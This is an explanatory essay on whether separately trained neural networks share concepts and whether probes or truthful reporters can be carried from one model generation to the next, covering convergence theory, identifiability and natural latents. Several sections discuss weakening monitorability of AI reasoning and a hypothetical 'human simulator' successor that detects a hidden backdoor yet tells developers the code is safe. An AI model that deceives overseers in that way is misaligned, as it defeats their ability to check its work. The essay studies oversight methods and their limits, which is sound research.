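# Do neural networks learn the same concepts, and could truthful reports carry over from one model generation to the next?

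## What must carry over when one model replaces another

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next, until the last layer produces an output such as the next word of a text. A layer's list for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Training starts from random values and determines what the numbers stand for, so two networks that start differently end up with different numbers for the same input. Yet researchers who compare separately trained networks often find a similar structure in both, with inputs that lie close together in one tending to lie close together in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that networks trained differently are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

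This similarity could be useful for AI safety. Developers replace their models often, and most of what they learn about the inside of one model applies only to that model. If the successor (the newer model, which may differ in size, data, architecture or training) shares the older model's concepts, developers might be able to translate a method that reads the older model's beliefs truthfully, instead of rebuilding and rechecking it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. One of its findings, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's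 *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models scale, which would leave overseers more dependent on actions and activations.

### A check that works on the older model

Suppose a company uses a language model to write and review software. Its developers want to know whether the model's internal state marks each piece of code as safe. The model's written answer, when someone asks, may differ from that internal state.

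The developers have a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the model's representations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The developers have spent months testing the probe on code with known flaws, and they trust it. They might instead have a reporter, a component or trained behaviour that answers questions in words about what the model believes.

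The successor model has wider representations (more numbers per list), more layers, and different training. The old probe has the wrong number of weights, and nobody knows which layer to attach it to. The developers could train a new probe in an afternoon, but checking it takes much more work, and the checking gets harder as the code becomes too difficult for human reviewers to judge.

Real code probes are much less accurate than the imaginary one in the example. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, fitted a separate linear probe to each of five openly downloadable models, using pairs of Python functions before and after a security fix. The best layer differed between models, and was layer 7 in one and layer 21 in another. The probes were tested on 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data, each fixed by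 changing a single function. They scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 61 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) explains part of the shortfall. Across eight code models, the representations rank code by risk quite reliably, but the scores of safe and unsafe code overlap too much for a simple probe to separate the two. Probes like these also learn from labels for whether code is actually vulnerable, which may not match what the model believes. The example therefore assumes that a hard problem has been solved for the older model, and asks only whether the solution still works when that model is replaced.

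### The same property in rotated coordinates

A drastically simplified older model might represent each piece of code with two numbers. The first is positive for safe code and negative for unsafe code, and the second is positive for long code and negative for short code. Each axis is a feature, meaning a direction or component in a representation that tracks one property of the input. The developers' probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero, so its output depends only on whether the first number is positive.

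The successor holds exactly the same information, a quarter-turn round. Where the older model has (s, t), the successor has (−t, s).

| Piece of code | Older model | Successor | Old probe on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, long | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1, "unsafe": wrong |
| Safe, short | (1, −2) | (2, 1) | 2, "safe": right |
| Unsafe, long | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2, "unsafe": right |
| Unsafe, short | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 1, "safe": wrong |

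The probe gets all four right on the older model but only two on the successor, which is no better than chance, because it now detects short code. The rotation has destroyed no information, though. The distance between any two pieces of code is the same in both models (√10 for the first pair in the table), so the models would be identical by any measure that compares only distances.

Length is a realistic choice for the second axis. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. A probe that transferred badly and ended up measuring length could therefore still score above chance and seem to have partly worked.

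The developers can fix this by undoing the rotation. If they convert the successor's numbers from (a, b) to (b, −a), they recover the older model's coordinates, and the old probe works again. They can get the same result by rotating the probe instead, which changes its weights to (0, 1).

With real models nobody knows the rotation in advance, and the relation need not be a pure rotation at all, though *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to one. Researchers estimate a map, a function that turns one model's representations into another's. They run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix M and an offset b such that

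h_old ≈ M h_new + b,

where h_old and h_new are the two representations of the same text. The old probe computes the score w · h_old + c, where w holds its weights and c sets its threshold. Substituting the map gives

w · (M h_new + b) + c = (Mᵀw) · h_new + (w · b + c).

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives different rules for carrying probes and steering vectors from an old model to its successor. A probe with weights w becomes a probe on the successor with weights Mᵀw and a shifted threshold, where M is the map from the new model's representations to the old model's. A steering vector, which researchers add to a model's representations to change its behaviour, is carried across by the forward map, from old to new. The map's offset drops out because the vector is a displacement. The two rules give the same direction if the map is a pure rotation, but generally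 not if it stretches some directions more than others. The paper fits its maps on neutral text with no labels for the concept, which is useful to the developers because they don't have to decide again which code is safe.

A translated probe can miss information that only the successor represents. Suppose the successor's representation is (−t, s, u), where u tracks whether the code leaks secrets through its running time, something the older model had no number for. M now has two rows and three columns, and the old weights (1, 0) become (0, 1, 0). The translated probe ignores u and gives the code the same score that the original probe would have given it using the older model's representation.

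The translation problem is older than probes for language models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an artificial agent whose goal is defined in terms of its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. If the agent replaces that ontology, the goal may no longer refer to anything. For example, an agent whose goal concerns the movement of atoms might adopt quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Like the probe rule, De Blanc's remedy is to find a function from the new model's states back to the old model's and evaluate the old goal on the result. In a small test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor of four cells and learns that there are five. A computer search for the best-fitting function matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the goal kept its meaning.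 The search split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells, so standing there would have about half satisfied a goal of standing in the old second cell.

### Two kinds of reporter

Developers can use a probe to answer only one fixed question, but they would rather ask a model anything in ordinary words and learn what it believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the problem of getting such answers its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

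In their scenario, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault with a diamond inside and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some sequences of actions end with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with so that it still shows a diamond. The system must somehow represent the tampering to predict that picture correctly. The designers attach a reporter that shares the system's internal computation, train it on situations that humans understand, and ask it whether the diamond is still there.

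Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways the reporter might have learned to answer questions. A direct translator converts the model's own state into human concepts and answers from those. A human simulator predicts what a human would conclude from the same video and list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose a piece of code contains a backdoor that no reviewer would find, but the successor's state registers it. A direct translator would say the code is unsafe, while a human simulator would say it is safe. The two give identical answers on code that reviewers judge correctly, so they are hard to tell apart in training.

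### Four claims between the old check and the new model

For the developers' old check to vouch for the successor, four things have to be true:

1. The two models arrange inputs alike.
2. A simple map carries the concept of code safety from one to the other.
3. The successor uses the mapped concept in its own computation.
4. What the successor says about code safety follows that concept, also where no human can check.

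A successor could be honest without the first two, but its developers would then have to establish its honesty with no help from the older model.

Two networks can be similar overall even if a particular concept in one has no counterpart in the other. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that standard similarity scores, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), measure the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks across a range of properties. If two models shared 999 out of 1,000 equally weighted properties, and the missing one were code safety, the score would barely change.

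A successful map also doesn't show that the successor uses what the probe reads. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read from the activations how many brackets were open at any point, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probe had found did not reduce accuracy on those versions. The networks depended on a single link, the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener. Blocking it cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, against 1.4 points for a link chosen at random. The networks had only two layers, though, and further interventions suggested that the readable directions do play some part in setting up the link.

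In full-sized language models, too, a probe can read information that has little effect on the output. How much effect it has varies between models, which complicates moving a probe from one to another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that simple linear methods could recover relations between a concept and its parent category in all four models tested. Editing the corresponding directions had a fairly strong effect on the words predicted in two Llama models, but often had little effect in Qwen3 14B. A successor might likewise still represent "safe" in the older model's sense but use a finer distinction to choose what code to write. The translated probe would then accurately measure something that doesn't affect that choice. A probe that finds nothing is also poor evidence that the model doesn't use the information. In the image models studied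 in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), swapping some middle-layer activations changed the network's count of objects, though probes could read little about the count from them.

Finally, a model can use a concept in its computation and still write something that does not reflect it. When Wiryadi asked the five code models for a written verdict, they gave the same word for the vulnerable function and its fix in 72 to 97% of cases, although the activations differed enough for a probe to rank the pair better than chance. Wiryadi did not test whether the models used that signal, so the result shows only that a model's words can omit what its activations contain. A human simulator would be more serious. A successor of this kind could detect the hidden backdoor, use that information to choose what to write next, and still tell the developers that the code is safe because a reviewer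 would have thought so. The developers could test it on all the code their reviewers can judge and never see a wrong answer.

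## Why training might lead different models to the same representation

Training rewards a network for its outputs and does not directly specify its internal representations, so similar representations in separately trained networks need an explanation. Huh and colleagues propose one, the platonic representation hypothesis. They expect networks to converge on a shared representation of how likely events in the world are to occur, and to occur together, even when their training objectives, data and kinds of input differ. Photographs and sentences record the same events, so a network that models either well enough should end up modelling the events themselves.

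Huh and colleagues compare representations by their kernels. A kernel lists the inner product of the two representations for every pair of inputs, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A rotation changes neither distances nor inner products, so the older model and its rotated successor in the code example have the same kernel.

### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause is the number of tasks a model must perform, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs might rely on ear shape alone, but fewer representations would work for one that must also count, locate and describe animals. Predicting the next word of varied text involves a huge number of tasks, so language models should have little freedom in which representations they learn.

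Model size may be another reason. If an objective has a single best representation, two small networks may be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and therefore closer to each other. This argument assumes that a best representation exists and that it is similar for different objectives.

A large network could still compute the right outputs in a needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues therefore also appeal to a bias towards simplicity, which they suppose is stronger in larger networks. Developers often encourage simplicity by penalising large weights, and training seems to favour simple fits even without a penalty.

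They also mention a more ordinary explanation: AI researchers share preferences and hardware. Many of them want systems that reason like humans, and they choose designs that suit the available chips. If this is why models are similar, the similarity would last only as long as researchers kept these habits, and a successor built in an unfamiliar way might not have it.

### A world in which convergence is provable

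Huh and colleagues prove convergence for a simplified world made up of a sequence of discrete events. An observation turns each event into a picture, a word or some other record. Observations are one-to-one, so an event always produces the same record and different events never share one.

Suppose each event is the weather in one hour. A quarter of the hours are rainy, a quarter are foggy and half are sunny. A camera records each kind of weather as one standard picture, and a diary records each kind as one word. One network receives only the pictures and another receives only the words.

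Both networks are contrastive learners. Each receives pairs of observations and has to tell positive pairs, which come from neighbouring hours, from negative pairs, which someone drew independently from the whole record. The network gives every observation a representation, and uses the inner product of two representations as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive. By Bayes' rule, the best possible estimate for observations a and b is

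log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [share of positive pairs / share of negative pairs].

P(a, b) is the probability that a neighbouring pair consists of a and then b, while P(a) and P(b) are the overall frequencies of a and b. The first term, called pointwise mutual information, is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. The second term is the same for all pairs.

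The table shows this calculation for weather that tends to persist. The second term is 1 because the calculation uses base-2 logarithms and two positive pairs for every negative pair.

| Pair, in order | Share of neighbouring pairs | Share by chance | Pointwise mutual information | Best inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1 | 2 |
| Fog, fog | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1 | 2 |
| Sun, sun | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
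| Rain, fog (or the reverse) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain, sun (or the reverse) | 1/16 | 1/8 | −1 | 0 |
| Fog, sun (or the reverse) | 1/16 | 1/8 | −1 | 0 |

A network can achieve these inner products with (1.41, 0, 0) for rain, (0.71, 1.22, 0) for fog and (0, 0, 1.26) for sun, or with any rotation of all three vectors together. For some tables of mutual information, no set of vectors has matching inner products. Huh and colleagues show that vectors can match the table, up to a constant, if different events occur together at similar enough rates and each event tends strongly enough to recur near itself.

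Because observations are one-to-one, the picture of rain appears next to the picture of fog exactly as often as the word "rain" appears next to the word "fog". The two networks therefore learn from the same table of co-occurrence rates and, if they train to the optimum, have the same kernel. In a check on real data, Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs gives roughly the same layout as colour words have in language models.

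The proof fails if observations are not one-to-one. Suppose the camera records both rain and fog as grey. Neighbouring hours are then both grey 3/8 of the time, against 1/4 by chance, so the picture network's inner product for rain and fog is 1.58, while the word network's is still 1. More training cannot close this gap, because rain and fog look the same in the pictures.

Huh and colleagues concede that a description cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that similarity between models may rise only to a ceiling set by the information the two kinds of input share and by each model's capacity, but they have not proved this. In their own tests, language and vision models reached a similarity score of only 0.16 out of 1.

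Two successive language models are more likely to reach the same representation than the camera and the diary, since both learn from text, often much of the same text. However, the proof covers contrastive learners, and language models learn mainly by predicting the next word.

### When predictions are identical

Another branch of theory, called identifiability, does cover next-word prediction. A typical language model's last layer produces a list of numbers, f(x), for the text x so far. The model also has an output vector g(y) of the same length for each possible next token y (a word or part of one). It computes the inner product f(x) · g(y) for every token, then turns the results into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling them to add up to 1. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that if two such models give identical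 probabilities for every text, multiplying one model's f(x) by a fixed invertible matrix gives the other's.

The proof is short. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities the scaling cancels, so the log of the ratio for tokens a and b is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). Two models with the same probabilities must agree on this number:

(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) · f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b)) · f₂(x).

Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation. If M pairs have linearly independent difference vectors in both models, the equations determine f₁(x) from f₂(x), using the same matrix for every text. This requirement is called the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 numbers in its last layer, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and it has about 50,000.

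This is the kind of matrix the developers need to translate their probe, but the theorem covers only the last layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that, after a linear fit, the models' last layers matched much better than three earlier layers did.

The theorem also requires the two models' representations to have the same width, but a successor's are often wider. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes that restriction. It shows that when two models make identical predictions, only the parts of their representations that affect the output must match, up to a linear map. The rest can differ arbitrarily.

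They also showed that linear probes can carry over between models with the same predictions. Suppose a linear probe on one model's representation of a text can reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?". Under suitable conditions, every other model with the same predictions also has such a probe. A probe for "Is this code safe?" would carry over in the same way. But such a probe reads the model's answer to the question. If the older model answers as a human simulator would, reporting what a reviewer would conclude, then so does the successor, and the translated probe reproduces the same mistakes.

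Developers replace a model to get better predictions, so the theorems' assumption that two models make identical predictions never holds exactly. The theorems are useful to developers only if models with nearly identical predictions also have nearly equivalent representations.

### When predictions are nearly identical

Models that make nearly the same predictions do not, in general, have similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to an output drawn from the first. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. The paper proves that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating the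 two models' representations.

Their construction relies on outputs that are very unlikely in both models. For example, an image classifier's representations might form clusters around a circle, with cats next to dogs and far from trucks. A second classifier might have the same clusters in a different order, with cats next to trucks. If its output vectors are reordered in the same way, both classifiers give every picture the same label. But for a picture of a cat, the second most likely label is "dog" in one classifier and "truck" in the other. Lengthening the output vectors pushes the probability of that label towards zero, which shrinks the divergence without moving the clusters. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation of such a pair, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the representations after the best linear fit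 never rose above 0.001.

They saw a similar shuffling in ordinary training. Two runs of the same image classifier, with only two numbers in the final representation, had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18). One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The correlation after a linear fit was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction, because the two runs' predictions were not close (the divergence was about 1.1) and two numbers leave very little room for ten classes.

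Nielsen and colleagues then found a stricter measure that does guarantee similarity. It compares log probabilities, so disagreements about very unlikely outputs count heavily. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of numbers in each representation. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.00065. Even the image classifiers, with M = 2, were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. In tests on artificial data, though, wider networks were closer to each other on the strict measure and had more similar representations, as the argument from size suggests.

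### Freedom in the hidden layers

The identifiability theorems do not apply to the earlier layers, where networks have more freedom because later layers can undo what earlier ones do. For example, the simplified older model represents code by two numbers, one for safety and one for length. Suppose one layer multiplies the length by 10 and the next divides it by 10, leaving every output unchanged. Before the multiplication, safe, long code at (2, 1) is equally far from safe, short code at (1, −2) and unsafe, long code at (−1, 2). Afterwards, it is about 30 away from the safe, short code and only about 10 away from the unsafe, long code.

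In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out this freedom completely for two-layer linear networks. They could choose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without affecting performance on the task. They also took a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same.

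A fitted linear map can undo a simple stretch, but it cannot restore information that one network has discarded. Some of the solutions carry irrelevant details of the input into the hidden layer and cancel them later, while others drop them immediately. A linear map from the second kind to the first cannot recover those details. When Braun and colleagues let a linear network's weights drift among solutions with identical outputs, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working.

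Such networks can exist, but ordinary training may never produce them. The digit network had an orderly hidden layer before anyone rearranged it. Braun and colleagues therefore asked what would favour orderly representations. They found that in linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. The solutions that best tolerate noise in the weights keep the hidden activations and output weights small, and they all have the same kernel.

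In a linear network, a later layer can undo any invertible change in an earlier one, however many tasks the network has to perform. Adding tasks therefore cannot determine the kernel by itself, but a preference for small activations and weights can. Convergence in the hidden layers would then depend on how developers train their models as well as on how well the models perform.

### World models and unlikely histories

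Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies transducers, which use hidden states to model a changing world. At each step, a transducer receives an action, then emits an observation and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. Cifuentes asks whether two transducers that give nearly the same probabilities to every sequence of observations must also have nearly matching states.

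A minimal linear transducer stores its state as a vector, applies a matrix at each step, and uses a vector no longer than its behaviour requires. If the behaviour of one such transducer is within a small ε of a reference transducer's, a linear map takes its states to the reference's with an error of at most a constant times ε. The constant depends on the reference behaviour and can be large. Without further restrictions on the models, similar behaviour does not guarantee similar representations, even for some simple behaviours.

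The state of a predictive transducer contains no information about the future beyond what an observer could work out from past actions and observations. Whether predictive transducers that behave similarly also have similar states depends on how one measures the distance between behaviours. Cifuentes constructs a sequence of behaviours whose distance from a target halves at each step, yet any map between their minimal transducers and the target's has an error of at least 1/2. This can happen because two systems may behave very differently after a history so unlikely that the difference barely affects ordinary measures. The minimal transducers do converge if the behaviours converge under a measure that compares predictions after every possible history, however rare.

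These results apply to language models only if the networks contain such transducers in roughly minimal form. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive structure inside transformers, the usual architecture of language models, but knows of none that found the linear kind.

### Shared attributes

None of these theorems identifies what the models have in common. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that the models share a record of which attributes apply to which things. In their statistical model, a representation is a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. Each input has only a few attributes, which are the same for every network, but the directions, their strengths and the noise vary between networks.

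If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the inner product of two inputs' representations mainly reflects how many attributes the inputs share. A dog and a wolf share many, so their representations should be close together in any good model. The exact distance between a dog and a tax form, which share almost none, depends on incidental details of the particular network. Representations in different models should therefore be more similar in which inputs are near neighbours than in their large-scale geometry.

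Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite representations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. These features often matched better between image and text models than the original representations did. The researchers also compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, and found more agreement on common words than on rare ones. The pattern suggested that noise shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, as ordinary sampling error does, so a word 100 times rarer would have 10 times the noise.

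The proposal assumes that all networks pick out the same attributes. Research on natural latents, hidden variables that explain the dependence between parts of the world, looks for conditions under which two models must share a concept.

### What this predicts for a successor

The theory suggests that a linear map should approximately relate the last-layer representations of a language model and its successor. The map should fit better if both models are large and learned from similar text, and it should fit best for common subjects. For earlier layers, the main reason to expect similar representations is that training tends to find simple solutions.

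Training does much less to constrain how a model represents a belief that rarely affects its predictions. Suppose two models predict identically except at one token in a million, where they diverge by 5. Their average divergence is 0.000005, which is smaller than any in the simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, and a test on ordinary text would almost certainly miss it. If those rare tokens depend on whether code contains a hidden backdoor, the two models could represent hidden backdoors in entirely different ways.

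Training probably leads different models to a similar general concept of vulnerable code, because that concept helps predict bug reports, patches and programmers' discussions. A specific flaw that nobody has noticed leaves few traces in text, but reviewers' opinions of the code may appear in many places. Training on such text is therefore more likely to produce similar representations of what reviewers think than of whether the flaw is there.

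## When one model's concepts are guaranteed to be expressible in another's

Two theories can make exactly the same predictions but explain them differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from it to ask which concepts are sure to carry over from one model to another.

Suppose each program in a large collection has two files, either both in Python or both in Rust. The two languages are equally common, and each file is independently as likely to be long as short. Alice supposes that a team picks a language and then writes both files in it. Bob supposes that one programmer writes the first file and a second programmer copies its language. Both accounts give each of the eight possible pairs of files a probability of 1/8, so no one can ever tell from the files alone who is right. Yet the hidden variable in Alice's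 account is only the language, while Bob's is the whole first file, including its length.

Statisticians have the same problem with factor analysis, which explains data such as test scores by a few hidden traits. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats the factor model as a minimal generative neural network. Even when the number of traits is known and the rotation is fixed, the hidden values behind the data remain partly ambiguous. So undoing a rotation, as in the two-number code example, may not be enough to match two models.

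Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. In the example of the developers with the code probe, Alice is the older model and Bob is the successor. If the older model's concept of safe code is a function of what the successor represents, a translation of the concept exists, though it may not be linear.

### What a translatable concept needs

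The theory concerns two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which both agents can observe. In the example these are the two files. It makes two assumptions. The first is agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. The second is mediation: each agent's hidden variable, or latent, explains all the dependence between the two parts. Once an agent knows the latent Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

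P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's latent may also have redundancy, which means that either part of the world alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which someone could tell from any of several small patches of a photograph. They call a latent natural if it has both mediation and redundancy.

| Possible latent | Explains why the languages match? | Readable from file 1? | Readable from file 2? |
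|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language and length of file 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language and length of file 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length of file 1 | No | Yes | No |

Only the language is a natural latent. Bob's latent, in the second row, is the whole first file. It mediates between the two files, but it also contains a length that can't be determined from the second file.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's latent did not determine the language, so that both Python and Rust were possible for some value of the latent. The two files are independent given that value, so Bob would expect some programs to have one Python file and one Rust file. But he agrees with Alice that such programs never occur. His latent must therefore determine the language, even if he has no word for it.

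A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator because every other mediator contains it. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts of the world, each latent is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that trained systems will often end up with natural latents because they are small. In their view, when a system has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel, training favors keeping this information and dropping the rest. They have not proved that training has this result.

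They do prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice her guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, and X₁ is itself a mediator, because once he knows X₁, he learns nothing new about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. If Alice's latent were "language and length of file 1", for example, the guarantee would fail when Bob used the second file as his latent, because the language can be determined from it but the first file's length can't.

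The two models have to meet different conditions, which suits the developers. The successor's latent only has to mediate between two separate parts of the world, and can also contain any amount of irrelevant information. The stricter condition is on the older model's concept, which must be readable from each of those parts.

### Coins and gases

The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Write M for the mediator, R for the redundant variable and H(R | M) for the average uncertainty about R that remains once M is known. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof that amounts to

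H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the number of bits of information that one part of the world still provides about the other when M is known. The other two are the redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a biased coin. Carol initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times (X₁) and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times (X₂). The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once Carol knows it. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because Carol can read it exactly from the first batch and the second batch nearly always has the same majority.

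The exceptions occur when the coin is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is that close to one half. About 6% of the possible biases fall in that range, where the doubt is roughly one bit, which suggests an error of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's general bound includes this error twice, once for each batch, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The first batch has no redundancy error, so the inequality above lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and someone who guessed the majority from the bias would be wrong a little over 1% of the time.

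The majority side is redundant but is not a natural latent, because it does not explain all the dependence between the batches. Temperature comes closer to meeting both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk containing many molecules gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions of the molecules in two well-separated chunks are close to independent, because chaotic collisions wipe out any other connection. If two physicists had different theories of gases, but both theories predicted the chunks equally well and explained how the chunks are related, both physicists would need something equivalent to temperature.

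### How much noise a concept can stand

Exact natural latents rarely exist outside idealized examples. Suppose that in one program in a hundred, the second programmer ignores the first file and picks a language by tossing a coin. Every combination of languages is now possible, so no informative variable can be computed with certainty from each file separately. Yet the language of one file still gives 0.955 of a possible 1 bit of information about the language of the other. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) analyses an equivalent case and relates it to two measures from the 1970s. Gács and Körner looked for the largest variable that two observers can each compute with certainty, and Wyner for the simplest variable that explains all the dependence between them. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to coincide, and almost any noise prevents that.

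Its sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates how close to natural a latent can get when the two observables are noisy measurements that follow a joint bell curve. If the latent explains all the dependence between the measurements, at least one of them lacks ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more of information about the latent that the other would supply, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.46 bits. If the latent leaves some dependence unexplained, the unexplained dependence and the missing information can both be kept to 0.18 bits, or to 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1. A similar limit applies when the latent is the bias of a coin or die, because a second run of the same length halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are.

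These errors matter most for concepts that are only weakly reflected in what can be measured. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.99 share 2.8 bits, so losing a fifth of a bit is tolerable. At a correlation of 0.5 they share only 0.21 bits, and each measurement alone leaves 0.29 bits undetermined in even the best-balanced latent that explains all the shared information. That is more than the measurements share, so there may be no shared concept worth translating.

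The calculation allows latents with some randomness of their own, whereas the translation theorem is about latents that the observables almost completely determine. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind with a comparable error. They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid. They posted a new proof in August 2026.

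*Condensation* (2025) describes Sam Eisenstat's theory of the same name, a rival to natural latents that also aims to explain how a mind should choose its hidden variables. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), the theory supplies assumptions and scores for selecting the more objective concepts, those that agents with different designs would both use.

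### When the successor predicts better

Mediation is the easiest of the assumptions for a language model to meet. Let X₁ be the first half of a text and X₂ the second half. When the model predicts X₂, X₁ can influence the prediction only through the activations that the model computed on X₁ and uses when processing later words. Together, those activations are a mediator under the model's own probabilities. A single layer's activations at one word usually are not, because the model can also use information from other words. The theorem therefore places the older model's concept somewhere in the successor's full internal state, which is much larger than the single layer developers would like to probe.

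The agreement condition is harder to meet, because a successor that predicts better can agree with the older model only on part of the world. That might be enough for simple code, where both models already predict well. On difficult code, the successor improves by making different predictions, so the theorem no longer applies.

It is also not enough for the two models' predictions to be close as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wentworth and Lorell showed this themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their example, a channel carries a message of one million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, and Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. The divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in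 either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to make either of them doubt their view. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, a difference of a million bits. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, so poor approximation to naturality does not explain the difference.

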